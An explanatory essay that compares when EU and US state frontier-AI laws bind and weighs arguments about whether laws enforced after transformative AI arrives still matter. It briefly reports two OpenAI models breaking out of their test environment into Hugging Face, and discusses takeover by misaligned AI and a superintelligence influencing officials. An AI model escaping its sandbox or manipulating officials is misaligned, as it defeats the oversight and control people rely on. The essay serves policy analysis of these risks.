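# Whether AI laws keep their value if transformative AI arrives before they are enforced

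## The question, the terms and the dates of the laws

The European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Legislators delayed every duty in those laws to give companies time to prepare, from three months in California to more than four years for some European duties. Public authorities need further time to hire staff and open cases. Meanwhile, AI systems improve from month to month. Some people who expect AI to transform society within a few years conclude that work on such laws is a waste because they will take effect too late. Others answer that there will still be much to govern, including who deploys the systems, how far they spread, who controls the computing power behind them and what their developers build next.

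Suppose a parliament passes a law today requiring developers to test AI systems for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and the requirement takes effect in two years. The systems it was written for arrive in one. Developers can legally release them untested, and by the time the requirement takes effect, firms, ministries and households already rely on them. If the harm that the test was meant to prevent has happened by then, the rule is moot, meaning that it can no longer change anything. But the law also covers later systems, and some developers may have tested the first ones anyway because they saw the requirement coming. The law's value depends on how much these two effects matter.

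### What it means for AI to "arrive"

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the research institute LawAI, base their argument in *Radical Optionality* on a similar definition. They assume there is a real possibility that such AI will arrive within ten years, and that the institutions to govern it take years to build, so a society must start building them before the AI's abilities appear.

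That definition is based on AI's effects, whereas two other common terms are based on its abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work about as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The capability threshold is the point at which AI systems first have the relevant abilities, whether or not anyone has released those systems or uses them widely.

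Transformative AI is unlikely to arrive on a single day, partly because AI abilities develop unevenly. A system can outperform nearly every human in one field and do worse than a competent clerk in another, so reasonable people can disagree about whether it can do "essentially all" cognitive work. In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. But they have not yet changed society as much as an industrial revolution would.

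A developer also has a system before anyone else does. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became the Illinois law, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for anything other than that party's research or evaluation. It covers a company's internal use of its own models in separate provisions. So a model can cross a capability threshold and be used inside the company for months before it is deployed in the legal sense. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, governments and households, comes later still. Historians can date the industrial revolution because they know how it unfolded, but people living through a transition don't yet know how it will unfold.

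Legislators in California and Illinois avoided the problem by using training compute to decide which models their laws cover. The laws apply to "frontier models", broadly trained general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This test is easy to apply because a training run passes that figure at a definite moment, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. Illinois leaves the assessment of ability to the companies. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary of the signed Act by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the largest developers must define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and may set several tiers. A company with several tiers could record three or four crossings for one line of models, perhaps years apart.

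A rule's value therefore depends on whether it binds before the event it addresses. For a duty to test before release, that event is the release. For a rule about internal use, it is the first day staff use the model, and for a law on unemployment or public services, it may be the point at which most employers have adopted AI. One of these rules can therefore bind in time for a given AI system even if another does not.

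### Four dates in the life of a law

The laws have no single date either. First, a legislature passes a text or a governor signs it. The text then enters into force, which makes it part of the law. Its duties begin to bind on the application date. An authority first uses its powers later, sometimes much later. Press reports tend to describe both entry into force and application as "takes effect", which is much more misleading for European laws than for Californian ones.

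The EU's AI Act separates all four. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it imposed no duties on developers that day. The European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) set the original schedule. Bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025, and duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, applied from 2 August 2025. The schedule delayed Article 101, which covers fines for those providers, so for a year the European Commission had no power to punish them for breaching their duties.

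That year ended on 2 August 2026. Since then, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

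In July 2026, the duties on general-purpose models had applied for eleven months, but the AI Office was still weeks away from gaining its powers of investigation. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes an incident that month in which two OpenAI models, acting on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside their test environment. OpenAI confirmed the break-in. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

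The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A request for information is much milder than a fine, but it is a kind of enforcement, and the first ones came a little over two years after the Act became law.

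The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" AI. These cover AI in sensitive uses such as biometric identification, listed in Annex III, and AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, listed in Annex I. The duties for the first group were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for the second a year later. In July 2026 the EU legislators adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They explained in the preamble that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were behind schedule. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first group of duties would have applied.

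Gao cites a European Parliament research service briefing which found that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. National authorities will be responsible for enforcing much of the high-risk duties, so even with the new application dates, the duties may apply before the authorities are ready to enforce them.

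Lawmakers chose to delay only particular duties, though. The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than five months after the amendment was adopted. A ban like this depends less on the standards and assessment bodies that held up the other duties.

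### The American laws

State legislatures have set shorter schedules. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Its main duties on developers, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026. The state is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of the reported incidents by 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026).

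New York's legislators rewrote their law before it applied. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the result as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks the California statute. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement to January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final text also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules.

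That office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, nine months after the original signature (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday, 2026). By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Winter and Bullock's premise that governing capacity takes years to build looks somewhat too strong for New York, where a small office took about a year, but about right for the EU's national authorities.

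Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law's distinguishing feature is its requirement for annual independent audits. Incident reporting and several other duties apply from 1 January 2027, and the audit and safety framework requirements apply from 1 January 2028.

The table compares the dates. The European application dates follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the Omnibus.

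| Law and duties | Passed or signed | Duties bind from | Wait | Authorities can enforce from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | nearly 14 months | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (Annex III) | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | about 3½ years | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | just over 4 years | 2 August 2028 |
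| California SB 53, main duties | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 9 months from final text | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, incident reports and other early duties | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 6 months | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, frameworks and audits | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 18 months | 1 January 2028 |

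The two-year wait in the simple case is therefore realistic for some duties and badly wrong for others. For someone who expects transformative AI in the middle of 2027, the California law, the New York law and the EU's rules on general-purpose models would be in time, but the Illinois audits and all the European high-risk duties would be late. The claim that AI law will come too late can be assessed only for a named duty and date, with some allowance for delay, since both the Omnibus and the New York amendment moved dates back.

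### A formula for the disagreement

A little arithmetic helps to locate the dispute. The formula below is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it:

value = A + P(law first) × B + P(AI first) × C

B is the value of the law if authorities enforce it before transformative AI arrives, which is the case its drafters had in mind. C is its value if the AI arrives first. A is the value of early compliance, meaning anything developers do because they expect the duty to become binding, before it does. A counts in both cases. The probabilities of the two cases add up to one.

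Suppose the chance of AI arriving first is 0.6, so the chance of the law coming first is 0.4, and set B at 100. Someone who thinks a late law is worthless and that nobody complies early puts both A and C at zero. The value is then 0.4 × 100 = 40. Someone who puts A at 10 and C at 30 gets 10 + 40 + 18 = 68. The two agree about how fast AI is moving, but if another project for the same effort were worth 50, the first should drop the law and the second should keep working on it.

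Shorter timelines make the disagreement matter more. If the chance of AI arriving first rises to 0.9, the first person's figure drops to 10, while the second person's drops only to 47, of which 37 comes from A and C. A person who thinks the law is worth as much after the arrival as before it (C equal to B) can ignore the timing. C can also fall below zero, if a law written for older systems hinders better rules for newer ones. With A at zero and C at −20, the original 40 becomes 28.

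The formula treats arrival as one event, which it probably will not be, and each law as one duty, although every law here contains several. A more accurate calculation would apply the formula separately to each duty in the table, with a different probability each time. The formula also takes B as given, although a rule that authorities start enforcing a month before the threshold may do much less than one they have enforced for five years. Still, it separates the argument about probabilities from the argument about A and C, which people often treat as one. Forecasts of AI progress help estimate the probabilities, but they do not settle A, which depends on how companies behave before a duty binds them, or C, which depends on what a late rule can still affect. The dispute over the value of these laws is mostly about A and C.

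## The view that a law enforced too late is worth little

People who regard work on AI law as mostly wasted give two separate reasons. The practical one is that legislatures move more slowly than AI develops, so the law will seldom come first and P(law first) in the formula above is small. The more philosophical one is that superintelligence will either solve every other problem or make it irrelevant, so C, the value of a law when the AI arrives first, is close to zero. Someone who accepts only the practical reason can still want a late law, but accepting both leaves little reason to work on legislation.

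### Why national law might not move in time

In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Siméon Campos (simeon_c) estimated a 70 percent chance that national policy would have no strong positive effects if AGI came before 2030. He reasoned that politicians take notice only when their voters care, so advocates must first persuade the public, which would probably take more than seven years. He also thought it 85 percent likely that AGI would come from an organisation that was already trying to build it, and he counted fewer than 15 of those.

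Few people work on the problem, so lobbying a parliament takes time from other work. Campos recommended using that time to influence AI developers instead. An outsider might persuade a developer to set up or expand a team working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. A senior researcher who starts to take the risks seriously contributes to safety work instead of the AI race, and this change doesn't require legislation.

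A law written before anyone understands a risk may aim at the wrong thing, so starting earlier does not fully solve the problem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has said the company was cautious earlier partly because it saw a high risk that early legislation would create low-value compliance work and miss the main dangers. It instead supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, so that later laws could draw on what they revealed. If Amodei is right, laws tend to be badly aimed until a risk is understood, and lawmakers may then have little time to act before a law would come too late to matter.

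But Campos's claim is only about "strong" effects, by which he meant measures such as forcing developers to cut their most advanced models off from outside networks during training. A duty to report incidents could do some good without being that strong. His percentages for strategies also compare dates, so his 65 percent for working with national governments is the chance that such work is more promising if AGI comes after 2030 than if it comes before. It doesn't follow that a person does more good inside a company than in a ministry if AGI comes before 2030.

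Campos's forecast has so far been right about new laws but too pessimistic about what a government can do with powers it already holds. Three American states passed laws on frontier AI within four years of his post, and none of them comes close to meeting his standard. But in 2026 the US government acted very fast without a new statute. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, which forced the company to disable both.

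The choice between persuading companies and persuading legislatures has also become less stark. In September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. A developer that asks for regulation may still lobby for a weak version, but persuading it to take safety seriously may also help a law pass.

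Another weakness in this view is the condition "if AGI comes by 2030". Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the evidence cannot establish a single date and that people should spread their work across several. Someone who assumes AGI will arrive in 2030 would conclude that a law binding from the start of 2032 will be too late. But a forecaster whose single best guess is 2030 could easily give a 40 percent chance (an invented figure) to arrival in 2032 or later. By that estimate, the law has a 40 percent chance of being in time.

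One answer is to do the urgent work first. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney lists considerations on both sides without settling the balance. One that supports this answer is that people who plan for transformative AI to arrive early can still change course if it turns out to be far off, while the opposite switch is harder. He makes an exception for work that can't be rushed at the end. Much lawmaking seems to be work of this kind, because most of its delay comes from steps that must follow one another. A legislature that starts in 2029 can't make up the lost years by hiring more drafters. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor similarly warn in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that some work for long timelines also needs an early start. But they accept part of the practical argument, since they expect that no binding international agreement on transformative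 AI will be in place if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027.

### Triage instead of withdrawal

Miles Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, accepts that policy is late and argues for more of it. In late 2024 he had written that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, which it did not get. Early in 2026 he wrote that industry lobbying had watered down the California and New York laws, and that American pressure could weaken enforcement of the European one. California required frontier developers to publish a safety policy, but it did not require the policy to be good or anyone outside the company to check whether the company followed it.

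He proposes an "80/20" policy, which would remove 80 percent of the risk with 20 percent of the effort that a slower technology would have allowed. He expects governments to fail to prevent many serious harms, including an unjust economic transition, and wants them to concentrate on the worst cases, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon that kills billions or a permanent global dictatorship. For example, there are too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies, so he would audit at most the few dozen most capable, which worry him more than the rest, though he would like the others checked too.

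Brundage also disputes that the delay is inevitable. He had heard officials and company staff say that Congress is broken and that nothing happens in an election year, and he calls such views self-fulfilling. A bill won't pass if enough of the people who could advance it assume that it can't. This criticism is fair when applied to people who can help pass a law, but less fair when applied to a lone researcher whose decision to stay out of politics changes very little.

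Events since then partly support him. He urged states to build on the California and New York laws, and Illinois did so in July by requiring independent audits, but those audits don't begin until 2028. He had also hoped for a federal compromise before the November elections, but in September Lehane was still asking Congress to act.

### The argument that only alignment needs work now

The philosophical argument for this view does not depend on parliaments being slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) presents the argument and then responds to it. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself, so much that decades of progress take years or less. According to the argument, many of the problems that people want to prepare for will arise only after superintelligence exists. If the superintelligence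 is misaligned, it will take over and those problems will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them. The argument's conclusion is that only alignment needs work beforehand.

MacAskill and Moorhouse report that an "all-or-nothing" view of this kind is common among people who expect superintelligence, and they cite the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes for it. On this view, laws that make alignment more likely, such as a duty to test models before release, are worth having if they arrive in time, but laws on nearly everything else are not. The practical argument then rules out most of the alignment laws as well, because they will probably be late, so the two arguments together leave legislators very little to do.

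A law on the concentration of power, for example, would do nothing if transformative AI were misaligned, but it could still be valuable if the AI were aligned. The misaligned case alone therefore does not show that such a law is worth little. MacAskill and Taylor compare the value of reducing takeover risk with the value of improving the future if there is no takeover. They calculate the first as the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover, and the second as the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

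Suppose the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 70 percent, and a future without a takeover would be worth 0.5 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. Alignment work that raises the chance by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A law that raises the value of the future without a takeover by 0.01 is worth 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. Alignment work may still be the better choice if a percentage point there is easier to gain. But the possibility of misalignment reduces the value of other laws by only 30 percent in this example. Concluding that they are worth nothing also requires the argument's other claim, that an aligned superintelligence would solve everything else.

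#### Problems that come before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse first reply that some problems will arrive before any AI can manage them. AI might damage public debate before anyone can use it to repair the damage. More seriously, a group of people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence would not fix this, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, since AI could more easily help willing people who already hold some power than take over by itself.

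The example also shows that "aligned" is ambiguous. A system can do exactly what its owner wants when the owner wants to rule the country. Aligned AI could therefore lead to good outcomes or terrible ones, and laws made beforehand could affect which happens. The reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that a late law is useful, because a rule against seizing power with AI has to be in force before somebody tries it.

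#### Precedents and delays

Some opportunities to address a problem close before the problem arrives. Countries are now setting norms on autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and point out that the last significant one had stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. A law can shape later decisions in this way even if no authority enforces it until after the threshold, since people may go on treating it as the starting point. The space example is weaker than it looks, however, because for most of those 60 years hardly anyone could have profited from mining an asteroid, so few had reason to break the treaty.

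Institutions also take years to build, and superintelligence would not necessarily make people negotiate much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example from the pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. More computing power would not have shortened that notice period. Elections and terms of office also follow fixed schedules, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives will often have been chosen years earlier by voters or company boards.

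MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to pack a century of technological progress into less than a decade. That is a good reason to start early, but it also supports the sceptics' case. At ten times the normal pace, the 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and its first audit duties would bring 15 years of change. Legislators who begin now may have an institution ready in time, but the detailed rules they give it could be badly out of date by then.

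#### The veil of ignorance

One reply draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this idea to the race for superintelligence. The United States and China could agree now that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might well prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, but this reason to share disappears once one side has won.

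A simple model shows how the opportunity shrinks. Suppose each side needs four times the resources to get twice the benefit, so a share of s percent is worth √s. A side with probability p of winning everything then values the race at p × √100 = 10p and will accept any guaranteed share above 100p² percent. The gain from a deal is whatever remains after both sides have received their minimum.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Gain from a deal |
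|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | about 90% | under 1% | about 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The numbers depend on the assumed value of resources, but the gain shrinks towards zero for any two sides that dislike gambling. The same thing can happen inside a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power, those people will resist the restrictions.

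When parties accept a law before transformative AI arrives and carry it out afterward, as with most [schemes to share the wealth from AI], this is the best argument available.

The argument explains why the parties would sign, but not why the winner would later keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard, though they think AI could help. Short timelines also make the veil thinner, because the parties can more easily guess who will win. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, MacAskill and Taylor think that one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI. That forecast puts the race between the two countries closer to the bottom of the table than to the top, so the argument is least useful to people who expect short timelines, even though they need it most.

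#### Whether anyone would use the help

A superintelligence that could solve a problem will not solve it if the people in charge do not ask or ignore the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that rules on procurement and data made it hard for American and British civil servants in sensitive areas to use the best models available to the public. Politicians already choose many advisers for their loyalty. The help might also reach either most of the population or only the heads of a few companies. Laws on procurement and access could change this, and many of them would still be useful if they came late, because a ministry is better off getting good advice a year after the threshold than never getting it.

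#### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that some work can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a manual search for new drugs helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably come late in the intelligence explosion. They would still like a few people to build up expertise. By the same reasoning, a legislature can put off detailed safety standards for machines that nobody can build yet, but it has much less reason to put off rules on who may control the most capable AI.

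Most of their replies are therefore reasons to pass laws early. They refute the claim that only alignment needs work now, but they give much less reason to think a late law is valuable. What support they do give a late law comes mainly from precedents, agreements made behind the veil, and rules on access.

### Why some conclude that a ban must come first

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence agree that laws enforced too late fail, and conclude that governments must hurry. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, considers export controls and pre-release testing far too weak. He accepts the argument above about misaligned AI but sees no technical way to align it, so he thinks only an international prohibition would be enough. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, reasons similarly in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, warning that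 humanity will not get a second chance to avoid extinction.

Miotti thinks governments can monitor a ban today because advanced AI needs scarce chips and data centres that are visible from space. As algorithms and chips improve, however, he thinks the necessary resources could become too small to monitor within a few years. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), he urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. But passing a ban does not stop algorithms from improving, so unless his proposed ban also restricts research, it would become harder to enforce each year.

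A ban must also pass the same legislatures as any other law. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a permanent ban on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its new model Astra (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the government to back a similar bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Alina Maria Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Miotti himself sees minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation.

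The way a law is drafted can also make it too late. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the Sanders bill would ban. If so, the bill would come after AI had crossed its threshold, and would have to remove systems that people already use.

Others who fear that governments will run out of time want to slow AI down. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, told Axios in July that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Larsen spoke of spreading its development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. In the formula, such a delay raises P(law first) for every law. MacAskill and Moorhouse think mandatory testing before release could slow the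 fastest period of development. They think it would probably need international agreement, because otherwise it could favour the countries that ignored it.

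## The view that there is still much to govern after the threshold

Slowing AI down would give legislators more time. Some people think legislators will have plenty of time anyway, because an AI system has very little effect on the day it acquires an ability. A company has to turn the ability into a product and release it. Firms, hospitals and ministries then have to adopt the product, and their staff have to change how they work. If most of AI's benefits and harms come from these later steps, a law that takes effect after the ability appears can still govern them, and C in the formula would be well above zero.

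### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They compare it to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their core argument that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives individuals, organisations and policymakers many chances to shape both.

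They divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. Narayanan gives an example of each in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay. The last column below adds laws that could apply at each stage.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | Laws that could act there |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Rules on training and internal testing |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Conditions for release, product safety law |
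| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Professional rules, liability for harm |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Employment law, public procurement |

Each stage takes time, and better models don't necessarily speed it up. Users learn slowly, and organisations change even more slowly, especially where many parties have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the delay in replacing it is enormously costly.

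Existing law is one reason AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the safeguards against doctors using AI carelessly. Slow diffusion gives governments time to act, so a government that repealed these safeguards to speed up adoption would lose some of that time.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) goes further and denies that any capability threshold will have sudden effects. It distinguishes capability (how well a system solves set tasks) from power (how much it can change its surroundings). A model might be able to design a drug trial, but it can't run one on patients unless people let it. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that policymakers should not change what they do because a company announces it has built AGI. If they are right, a law can't come too late for AGI, because AGI's arrival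 will have no sudden effects.

### How quickly AI spreads

Software is a good test of this because programmers adopted AI early and leave records at each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, using data from 2022 to 2026. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. It used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the week of adoption may have been using it privately.

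The tools, which ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone, together raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180 percent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases by 30 percent. Some of this gap comes from the method. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers did not estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. The release figure therefore reflects only the two older kinds of tool.

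Demirer and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows the effect:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3. Suppose code and review both start at 1, so that output is also 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and people review as much as before, output rises by 21 percent. Ten times the code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by 26 percent. This ceiling holds only while people do the reviewing. If AI doubled both code and review, output would double.

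Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had multiplied since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with smaller changes on two other marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes much of the code inside AI companies, so it cannot show whether the same bottlenecks hold back AI research.

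Science may be following a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes agents that search the literature or analyse data in minutes instead of hours or days, and calls validation the new bottleneck. But this means only that ideas are coming faster than scientists can test them, and scientists may still be testing more than they used to.

Adoption can be fast. *Agentic Much* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, estimates that between 22 and 29 percent had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026, about a year after these agents emerged. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures that having access to a tool is different from using it regularly. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically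 in 2025, once a single product update, GPT-5, began choosing the model automatically.

The evidence so far is stronger for slow effects on final output than for slow adoption, so a legislature probably has more time to write rules on unemployment than rules on who may use AI tools.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

A case from November 2026 shows how a law can bind an AI system already in use. On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's deployment permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California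 Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction also covers the company's permit for driverless testing.

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways. Waymo pointed out that the construction incident had caused no injuries or collisions. Its cars could still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

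The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. One state's decision thus affected service nationwide, but only because Waymo chose to extend the pause beyond California.

The DMV could act within six days because Waymo already needed its permission to operate. The permit created a continuing duty, one that binds for as long as a company runs a system, so the department didn't need a new law for each version of the software. The cars were also in public view, and a single company controlled all of them and could withdraw them at once. An AI model with open weights is hard to regulate in this way because anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer's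 internal use of a model is also hard to regulate in this way, since outsiders may not know about it.

Even with cars, the authorities needed several attempts. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over the same problem and filed a federal recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, and the problem came back. Regulators can learn this way when each failure does little damage. The case is therefore good evidence that law can govern AI after deployment, but only for harms that are visible and small enough to correct.

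### The reply that self-improving AI would overturn the estimates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, thinks the slow pattern will end. Its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop. The resulting systems would be so capable that estimates based on today's AI would no longer apply.

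In its reply, the AI Futures Project also disputes the evidence that AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project answers that such software is sold to the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. It gives the example of doctors, who began using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve it, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how often the doctors followed the advice.

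More important for the law, the AI Futures Project expects the adopters that matter most to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company gets its newest model first and can use it without waiting for a sale or retraining its staff. Its employees are unusually good at using AI, and few regulations restrict that use. If AI speeds up AI research inside these companies, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers will not delay that research. The group adds that a superintelligence could then remove other barriers, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

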